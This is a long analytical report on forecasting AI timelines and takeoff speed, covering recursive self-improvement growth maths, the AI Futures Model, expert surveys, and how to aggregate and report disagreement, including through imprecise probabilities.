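| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3T | 3.4T |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. They take four times as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 1.2, and twenty doublings take twenty times as long. When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time (9.2T at r = 1.2), as with the superexponential curve for time horizon, so in practice software would have to reach some limit first. An error in T matters much less, because it changes every total by the same proportion.

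A range for r that includes 1 therefore covers both futures in which progress speeds up and futures in which it slows down. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to r = 0.8 and r = 1.2, which are invented weights. The average r is 1, which implies steady progress and ten doublings in 10T, an outcome the forecaster has ruled out. Averaging the two times gives 15T, which the forecaster has also ruled out, because ten doublings take 25T if r is 0.8 and 6.3T if r is 1.2.

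### Measuring r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, if both rates have been steady. Neither rate is well known. Research effort combines staff with computing power for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. The total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, but no public data show how much of it companies use to run AI systems that do research.

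Suppose that research effort triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency. For pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, one estimate is 2.5-fold at the largest scale and another is 3-fold. For the whole training process, the estimates are 3.5-fold and 10-fold. Dividing the logarithm of each estimate by log 3 gives r values of 0.83, 1.0, 1.14 and 2.1. The estimates do not all measure the same thing, so they need not conflict, but a forecaster has to pick one, and that choice alone can move r from below 1 to above it.

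Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the evidence they reviewed that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. They seem right to say "could", because the historical figures come from periods when humans did nearly all the research. Applying those figures to AI researchers assumes that extra AI labour works like extra human labour.

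r may also change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the software that it is good at improving and then has to wait for the others. Some parts have a low ceiling. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already reach 50% of the best possible efficiency, they have one doubling left.

### From a range to a probability

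*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a Forethought paper, puts probabilities on r and two other inputs.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over all the research | 2 to 32 times |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Room for software to improve before it reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) |

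Davidson and Houlden spread the probability for r evenly on a logarithmic scale, so r is as likely to lie between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6. They hold computing power fixed and measure AI progress in years at the recent pace, counting each tenfold rise in effective compute as one year. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years of progress into the same period.

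The simple equation can show where the 60% comes from. Three years of progress is a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so efficiency doubles about every seven months before any speed-up. To fit ten doublings into a year, AI must initially speed up software progress twofold if r = 2, nearly fourfold if r = 1.2, and about fifteenfold if r = 0.8. Drawing r and the initial speed-up independently from the paper's ranges, and ignoring the limits, gives a 59% chance of ten doublings within a year.

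The 59% chance of three years of progress in one averages a 92% chance in draws with r above 1 and a 13% chance in draws with r below 1. Hardly any value of r gives a chance close to 59%. Most of the uncertainty is about whether r is above or below 1, but a reader who is told only "60%" might picture a moderately fast takeoff.

The estimate also depends on whether probability is spread evenly over r on a logarithmic or an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, 58% of the probability lies above r = 1, and the chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%. On an ordinary scale over the same range, those figures rise to 81% and 80%. A logarithmic scale is sensible for a quantity that people compare by ratios, but the evidence for the two ends of the range does not require it. Without a distribution, the range barely narrows the estimate, since the chance is zero at r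 = 0.4 and 100% at r = 2 or more.

The third input, the room for improvement, matters mainly when r is above 1. Six orders of magnitude is about twenty doublings. At r = 2, twenty doublings take only slightly longer than ten, so the limit determines how far the explosion goes but has little effect on how long it lasts. At r = 0.8, twenty doublings take 164T, so software would not get near its limits for a long time.

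This input also has the least evidence behind it. The estimate came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then having others review their guesses. In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson agreed that it was "totally fair" to say the range should be much wider, with more probability on dramatic explosions. A wider range would mostly affect the 20% figure, because ten years of progress is impossible in any run where the limit is less than ten orders of magnitude away.

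### Can labour replace computing power?

So far, twice as many AI researchers have meant twice as much research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and in a software-only explosion the supply of chips is fixed. How much this limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ per cent.

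When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough clever planning can make up for a shortage of experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed while labour grows a hundredfold. With σ = 2, research effort grows 30-fold. With σ = 1, it grows tenfold. With σ = 0.5, it almost doubles, and even infinite labour would only double it.

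Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built this into a growth model:

rate of software improvement = θ × A^φ × F(computing power, labour)^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and θ a constant. F is research effort, which combines the two inputs according to σ. The exponent φ captures whether existing progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. In this notation r is λ/(1 − φ). The condition for explosive growth changes with σ:

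- **σ above 1:** φ + λ must exceed 1, which is the same as r above 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1, where γ is the weight of computing power in research.
- **σ below 1:** φ must exceed 1 by itself.

In the middle case, the threshold that r must exceed for an explosion rises to 2 if labour and computing power have equal weight and λ is 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 26% longer than the last instead of 11% less, and ten doublings take 35T instead of 6.3T. In the last case, r no longer determines whether software explodes. Research effort hits a ceiling, and software can explode only if progress makes further progress so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

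They then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this suggests that computing power easily substitutes for researchers, and the first specification gave a σ of 2.58.

The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so it counts how many such experiments a company can afford instead of measuring its raw computing power. Frontier models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero,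 extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

Both estimates use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power for most of them, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates of σ would not change. If the ratio varied, both estimates could be wrong. The second is more vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changes. The size of the ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went on final training runs and 90% on experiments, though the two sources may define these categories differently.

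Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the specifications. The first has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it enormously. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. Averaging the two estimates would be a mistake here too, because the result, 1.24, would make computing power and labour mild substitutes, which neither specification supports.

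### Before AI can do everything

Human labour can be a bottleneck too, as long as some research tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how much research is possible with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the tasks are complements, and there are L human researchers, the ceiling is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

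where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 18 times the human workforce if σ is 0.2, 100 times if σ is 0.5, and 100,000 times if σ is 0.8. All three values count as complements. At 0.2 the last tenth of the work is a serious obstacle, while at 0.8 other limits would probably bind first. A forecaster who knows only that σ is below 1 knows that there is a ceiling, but has almost no idea how high it is.

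Cunningham and colleagues also calculated that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared. At 15 points a year, the pace that the AI Futures Project assumed in August, 9% a point compounds to a 3.6-fold rise in productivity each year, and 15% a point to an eightfold rise. The 9% estimate is based on the uplift that AI engineers report in surveys, so the doubts about those surveys apply to it too. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and do not rule out that it will soon exceed 15%.

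### Takeoff in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has changed its central estimate from successive doublings of the speed-up from AI getting shorter to their getting longer. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 2 in the simple equation. In the model that replaced it in December 2025, the median ratio with Lifland's inputs was 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Doublings still got shorter in 38% of the simulations.

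Three inputs determine that ratio: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical researchers, how quickly AI gains research taste as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Most of the change came from the second input. The forecasters estimated it indirectly, from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other skills, and their estimates differ. In August 2026 Lifland raised his value from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from a new test of research taste. Halstead used 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3.

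In this model, a ratio above 1 makes the speed of takeoff depend more on how many chips the company can add. Takeoff need not stall, because computing power keeps growing.

In August, the AI Futures Project also changed the structure of its model. In the earlier version, a better training method immediately improved the simulated AI researchers. In reality, someone first has to train a new AI with that method, and the new version simulates those training runs. Takeoff became somewhat slower on both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

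The simple equation shows why retraining time slows the fastest scenarios most. At r = 2, the tenth doubling takes only 4% as long as the first, so if the first takes two months, the tenth takes under three days. Suppose retraining prevents any doubling from taking less than a quarter of T, an invented figure. This limit changes nothing at r = 0.8, and at r = 1.2 ten doublings still take 6.3T. At r = 2, ten doublings take 4.1T instead of 3.3T, and twenty take 6.6T instead of 3.4T. The limit also stops progress from becoming infinite in a finite time, because each doubling takes at least a quarter of T.

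All three forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland made takeoff faster, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Such adjustments can be large. The model's probability of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years was 43%, and in December he had raised it to 60%. Kokotajlo also made takeoff faster, for reasons he had given before, which were similar to Lifland's.

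Halstead adjusted both the short and long ends of his forecast for the time from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the project's name for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for the automation of hardware research, he gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability. To allow for bottlenecks that might be missing from the model, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months.

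The maximum lengths strongly affect Halstead's estimate. Whatever the model produces, at least a quarter of the simulations end within two years, at least half within five and at least three quarters within ten. If the model had put every takeoff at fifty years, his median would still be at most five years. His reasons for the caps are plausible, but he chose the numbers by judgement. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to stress-test influential takeoff models and publish sensitivity analyses, but a test that varied only the model's inputs would not show how much the caps affect the result.

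Takeoff speed is also linked to the timeline. In the December version, doublings shrank at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Part of this link arises because the model assumes that progress in coding and progress in research taste are correlated. Kokotajlo was not sure that the link is right. He reasoned that if AI takes longer to arrive, far more computing power will have accumulated by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. Anyone who combines a timeline from one source with a takeoff speed from another is, usually without noticing, making an assumption about this link.

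In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028, which requires both an early start and a fast takeoff. In Davidson's toy model, one of the methods they used, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if a software-only explosion happens, which in the simplest case means that r is above 1. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is evidence about T, the pace at which the loop starts, but much weaker evidence about r. Even if r is 0.8, research speeds up when AI first joins in, and the doublings get longer only afterwards.

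## How should disagreement between experts be combined and reported?

Experts choose different values for inputs such as r, and few readers can check their reasons. Most people therefore see AI timelines as a summary of many opinions, such as a survey median. That summary depends on the question's wording and the method used to combine the answers.

### One survey, several dates

Grace and colleagues ran their survey in October 2023 and published it in a journal two years later. They wrote to about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, and 15% replied.

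Every question about dates came in two forms, and each respondent saw only one. Half the sample estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching the milestone within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Their median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

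The half of respondents who named dates put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while the half who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. That 17-year gap is wider than the 13 years by which the combined median moved between the 2022 survey and this one. Sarma and colleagues write that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, which understates the effect on this question.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a far bigger difference, producing the median of 2116 for full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own areas had covered since they started work, and extrapolating. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042. One survey of one profession thus yields the dates 2040, 2042, 2047, 2057 and 2116.

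Grace and colleagues count framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. An average over many people can be accurate if their errors cancel out. But a framing effect pushes everyone who sees the same wording in the same direction, so a larger sample does not remove it.

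A larger sample can make the result look more certain than it is. The band around the average curve in the published chart shows how precisely the sample estimates the average view of AI researchers. It was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered. Individual forecasts were still widely scattered, yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

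### Are the two answers two edges of a range?

A blog post, *Imprecise Probability I*, suggests that the framing gap might not be a mistake. Suppose a researcher has a credal set instead of a single distribution. When a survey asks for the year the chance reaches 50%, the researcher names the earliest year that any distribution in the set gives. When it asks for the chance by a given year, the researcher gives the lowest chance that any distribution assigns. The answers then differ because the first reflects the earliest timelines in the set and the second reflects the latest.

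With an invented set of two distributions, one reaching 50% in 2040 and the other in 2057, a single researcher could reproduce the survey's whole gap without inconsistency. The post offers this only as a possible explanation. The survey cannot test it, because nobody answered both forms, but other studies could:

- **Ask the same people both forms, some weeks apart, and then ask for their range outright.** People who state wide ranges should show large gaps between their two answers.
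- **Ask for the chance that the milestone will not have arrived by a given year.** A person who always reports the lowest admissible chance will give two figures that add up to less than 100%, and the shortfall will equal the width of the range. A person with one distribution should give figures that add up to 100%.
- **Change the periods from 10, 20 and 50 years to 5, 10 and 15.** The edges of a credal set would stay where they are. Respondents who take a hint from the periods on offer would move their answers.

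The proposal has difficulty explaining a second effect in the informal observation it sets out to explain. People who give only a 10% date answer differently from people who give it alongside 50% and 90% dates. The credal set is the same in both cases, so its edges cannot explain the difference, but hints in the question could. People may also have ranges but answer from an arbitrary point inside them that depends on the wording. Their answers would then vary when the question was repeated, instead of staying at the edges. For now, the framing gap is weak evidence that forecasters have ranges, but good evidence that a survey median is less exact than it looks.

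### The spread at the end of 2026

The survey answers behind the 2047 forecast are now three years old. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has since released the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

More recent forecasts come from smaller groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). In November 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published two relevant conversations. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center,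 who had recently joined OpenAI's board.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists |
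| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowing down |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | 10% to 20% before 2029 | |
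| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | |

The conditions on a forecast can matter as much as its dates. The panel's median of 2050 is only three years later than the survey's 2047, but it assumes a condition that the median expert gave only an 80% chance of being met at all. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance by 2050 if the condition is met gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. These figures are rough because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if it is met.

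The November forecasts are conditional on no slowdown, which has an effect in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader puts the chance of a slowdown that would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI beyond 2028 at 30%. A 50% chance of it arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown then becomes 35% overall. The panel's figures already allow for a slowdown, so the 35% is comparable with them and the 50% is not.

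Differences in definitions and conditions do not explain all disagreement between experts. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo put its chance at over 50%. Erdil attributes the gap mainly to how likely each thinks a software-only explosion is. According to Patel, the two agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different and that either one warrants a serious plan.

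### Averaging, enveloping and listing

Suppose a government office has to present several forecasts of the same milestone to a minister. It could average them, report the lowest and highest probability for each date, or list them separately.

The table below compares Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 of when Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive with that of an invented sceptic whose median is 2060. For Kokotajlo, it adds up the probabilities that Forethought gave for each US presidential term.

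| | By January 2029 | By January 2033 | By January 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 28% | 63% | 76% |
| Sceptic (invented) | 4% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 16% | 38% | 50% |
| Envelope | 4–28% | 13–63% | 24–76% |

The average is a proper distribution, so the minister can use it to calculate expected values, but it hides the disagreement. The average for January 2033 would also be 38% if both forecasters had said 38%, and then there would be nothing to learn by asking who is right. Because these two said 63% and 13%, finding out who is right would move the forecast 25 points up or down, so a study that could settle the matter might be worth a lot of money.

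The average also depends on the weights and the method of averaging, which the figure alone does not show. Giving Kokotajlo twice the sceptic's weight raises the figure for January 2033 from 38% to 46%, and giving the sceptic twice Kokotajlo's weight lowers it to 30%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 34% with equal weights. Averaging the two medians, 2030 and 2060, gives 2045, while the median of the averaged distribution is January 2037.

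Averages of linked quantities can mislead too. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance to early arrival and an 80% chance to fast takeoff, another gives 20% to each, and both treat the two as independent. The first forecaster's chance of both happening is 64% and the second's is 4%, for an average of 34%. A reader who sees only the 50% average for each event, and knows that both forecasters treat them as independent, will multiply the averages and get 25%.

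The envelope shows the disagreement but loses the shape of each forecast. Kokotajlo gives a 35% probability to arrival between January 2029 and January 2033, and the sceptic gives 9%. Yet a cumulative curve within the envelope can rise from 4% to 63% over that period, which implies a 59% probability of arrival, or stay at 20%, which implies 0%. The envelope therefore allows any probability from 0% to 59%, although the two forecasters differ by only 26 percentage points.

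The envelope also doesn't reflect how many people hold each view. Nine forecasters at 63% and one at 13% produce the same envelope as one at 63% and nine at 13%, although the averages would be 58% and 18%. Each extra forecaster can widen the envelope but never narrow it. In a survey of thousands it soon becomes almost uninformative, because a single respondent who answers "never", as some in Grace's survey did, keeps the lower edge at zero.

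Listing the forecasts separately loses none of this. It shows that Kokotajlo, who gives a high chance for 2029, also gives a high chance for 2037, and it leaves room for each forecaster's reasons. But readers still have no single number and may simply choose the forecast that suits them. Ord expects many ministers to treat broad uncertainty this way. Also, 2,778 forecasts are too many to list, and a shorter list gives whoever compiles it a good deal of power.

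With two or three forecasters, it is probably best to list each forecast beside the average and the weights used to calculate it. For a large survey, a report can instead give the average and the spread of individual answers. The envelope is most useful for checking whether the choice of weights affects a decision. If the decision is the same at both ends of the envelope, nobody needs to settle the weights.

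### Can forecasters earn their weights?

A good track record would be the natural reason to give one forecaster more weight than another, and there is now some early evidence on track records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

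In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

These results justify moving some weight from slower forecasts to faster ones, but not dropping the slower ones entirely, because the results come from one stretch of unusually fast progress. In such a period, people who forecast the fastest progress will score well whether or not their reasoning is good. A forecaster who was right about 2026 may also have no special insight into 2040.

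### The case for one wide distribution

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord advises responding to expert disagreement with one broad distribution, partly out of respect for one's peers. A narrow distribution would imply that well-informed people who disagree with you have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly than you do. Many of them come from other fields and rely on evidence and rules of thumb that no one person can judge. Most of them also have broad distributions. Ord thinks a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice, since their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped considerably.

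Ord's own median for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it will arrive within five years.

A distribution this wide can resolve some disputes. Ord suspects that people often describe different parts of the same distribution. If one person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both are right under Ord's distribution. Reporting the full distribution also avoids false precision. Ord thinks most people would take "4 years" to mean something like "between 3 and 5 years", even when the forecaster has a far wider range in mind.

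The argument against narrow distributions is strong, but it gives much less support for any particular wide one. In the example above, changing the weights moved the chance for January 2033 from 30% to 46%, and both mixtures are broad. Respect for one's peers rules out a weight near zero for either forecaster, but it gives no reason to prefer one third to two thirds. Equal weights are a natural default when nobody can rank the experts. Using them still requires deciding who counts as an expert, and whether three colleagues who use the same model should count as three experts or one.

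Ord's distribution also predates the evidence that led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts in November. The milestones differ, but Ord's 10% chance by about 2029 is far lower than the November forecasts of 35% to 65% before 2028. A mixture that included the November forecasts would place much more probability on the next few years.

### Stating how much rests on assumptions

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too strong for anyone to believe with confidence. In one form, "duelling certitudes", experts publish contradictory exact answers because they have made different strong assumptions. Manski recommends starting with what the data show under weak assumptions, which is usually a range, then adding stronger assumptions one at a time and reporting how the range narrows. Readers can then use the narrowest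 range whose assumptions they find credible.

The survey of AI researchers is a good test case because 85% of the people contacted did not answer. Those who did gave high-level machine intelligence, on average, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. We don't know what the average would have been if everyone had replied.

| Assumption about those who did not reply | Average chance by 2047 among all contacted |
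|---|---|
| None | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| Their average is within 10 points of the respondents' average | 41.5% to 58.5% |
| Their average is the same | 50% |

The top row lets the average answer of the missing 85% be anything from 0% to 100%. Few people would assume so little, since Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the survey's content, paid participants and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The middle row uses an invented assumption, but these facts make it believable. A reader who quotes 2047 implicitly accepts the assumption in the bottom row. All three rows describe what AI researchers think. To treat the result as the chance that the milestone will arrive, a reader must also assume that AI researchers are good forecasters and that the question's wording did not mislead them.

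### Likelihood, confidence and resilience

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses two scales to report uncertainty. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. For example, we can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads.

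The estimate of 35% to 65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 almost exactly matches the IPCC's "about as likely as not" range, but confidence in it would be low because the evidence is thin and the experts disagree. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should not use that phrase to express a lack of knowledge. AI forecasters could usefully adopt the same rule, since "fifty-fifty" can mean either that a forecaster has weighed the evidence and judged the odds to be about even or that they don't know.

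Using two scales separates the probability from the strength of its support, but a planner cannot tell from "low confidence" how far the probability might move. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about forecasting, recommends giving the exact number and its resilience, meaning how much the forecaster expects the number to change with more work. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that five more hours of research would probably shift the figure by about 6 percentage points. Lewis objects to vaguer wording and to rounding because both lose information. In forecasting tournaments, even mediocre forecasters' predictions became less accurate when researchers rounded them into seven broad bins.

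Past revisions give a rough idea of how resilient an AI timeline is. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier in the eight months to August 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks a number of forecasters and finds that only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date in 2025, whereas everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A consistent forecaster cannot predict the direction of the next revision, because a predictable direction would be a reason to revise now, but can report its likely size.

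Such estimates can themselves be overconfident. In November, the AI Futures Project inferred a speed-up that had looked very unlikely under its August forecasts, so a resilience figure published in August would probably have been too small.

### Do ranges cost trust?

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that the public will stop believing them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw a numerical range noticed that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in it and in its source fell only slightly, if at all. Verbal statements that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more.

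This is good evidence for putting numbers on uncertainty instead of hedging in words. It may not carry over fully to AI timelines, because the experiments dealt with facts about the present and recent past, which already have a true value that an official body has tried to measure. Readers might take a range of 13% to 63% for a future event as an admission that nobody knows. They would be close to right, and a report that gave only the average of 38% would have earned their trust by hiding the range.

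### A model report

Here is how a short report might present the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, assuming that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down. Ege Erdil gave it 10% to 20%. They differ mainly over whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. Evidence that each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last, without extra chips, would support Kokotajlo's forecast, while evidence that doublings are getting longer would support Erdil's. Confidence in any single figure is low because direct evidence is scarce, and much of it comes from inside one company that has not published the details. The forecasts could also change quickly. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds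 to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he thought that one would probably arrive in 2027. A reader who needs one number can use 35%, the average of 15% for Erdil and 55% for Kokotajlo, but should first check whether the decision would be different at 15% or at 55%.

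## What is an imprecise probability, and what does one for AI timelines look like?

A reader who checks a decision at both 15% and 55% uses two probabilities for the same event, and imprecise probability theory has rules for doing this consistently. The theory starts from the credal set, the set of probability distributions a forecaster regards as admissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one precise forecast and the members together represent the forecaster's beliefs.

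Two judgements in the August 2026 post by Lifland and colleagues can form a small committee. The AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought both figures too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%. A reader who cannot decide whether to trust the model or Halstead's doubts about it could treat both forecasts as admissible, although Halstead did not offer these numbers as a range.

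### Lower and upper probabilities

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For an Automated Coder by January 2030 they are 60% and 70%. For no Automated Coder by then they are 30% and 40%. The distribution that makes arrival most likely also makes non-arrival least likely, so the two pairs are linked:

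upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A

Here 70% = 1 − 30%. With a single distribution, the lower and upper probabilities are equal, so a low probability for an event means a high one for its opposite. With a credal set, the lower probabilities of an event and its opposite can both be low, so a forecaster can report that there is little evidence for either. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, give this as a reason for going beyond ordinary probability.

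Many authors also require a credal set to be convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. The set above then also contains a forecast of 65% by 2030 and 85% by 2035. Adding these averages doesn't change the bounds, since an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers it averages. The averaging applies to probabilities, not to inputs such as r.

### Buying and selling prices

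The statistician Peter Walley tied these numbers to betting in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). For a bet that pays £100 if an Automated Coder exists by January 2030 and nothing otherwise, the lower probability corresponds to the most the forecaster would pay for it, and the upper probability to the least they would accept to sell it. A forecaster with a range of 60% to 70% would buy at £60 or less, sell at £70 or more, and do neither in between.

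In the older betting account of probability, the forecaster names one fair price and must be willing to take either side of the bet at that price. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, presents Walley's version as a relaxation of this account. The relaxed version still implies the link between lower and upper probabilities. Someone who sells the bet for £70 gains £70 if no Automated Coder arrives and loses £30 if one does. Buying the opposite bet for £30 has the same results. A lowest selling price of £70 for a bet on arrival is therefore the same commitment as a highest buying price of £30 for a bet on non-arrival.

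The blog post *Imprecise Probability I* calls the gap between the prices a bid-ask spread, and notes that spreads on a company's shares widen before an earnings call, when new private information may reach the market. This example shows a weakness in the betting account, because a spread can come from fear of better-informed traders even when the trader's own belief is precise. Staff at AI companies, for instance, see results that outsiders do not, so an outsider with a precise probability of 65% would be unwise to trade with them at £65. Walley's prices therefore make most sense as offers to somebody who knows no more than the forecaster does.

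### Two tests of consistency

The first test is avoiding sure loss. Suppose a forecaster would pay £60 for the bet on arrival by January 2030 and £50 for the bet on non-arrival. Somebody could sell the forecaster both bets for £110. Exactly one will pay £100, so the forecaster loses £10 whatever happens. A set of ranges passes the test if at least one probability distribution fits inside all of them. None fits here, because the chances of arrival and non-arrival would have to add to at least 110%.

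Coherence is stricter. Suppose a forecaster gives these ranges, the second of which is invented.

| Arrival of an Automated Coder | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 60% | 70% |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | 5% | 30% |
| Later or never | 10% | 20% |

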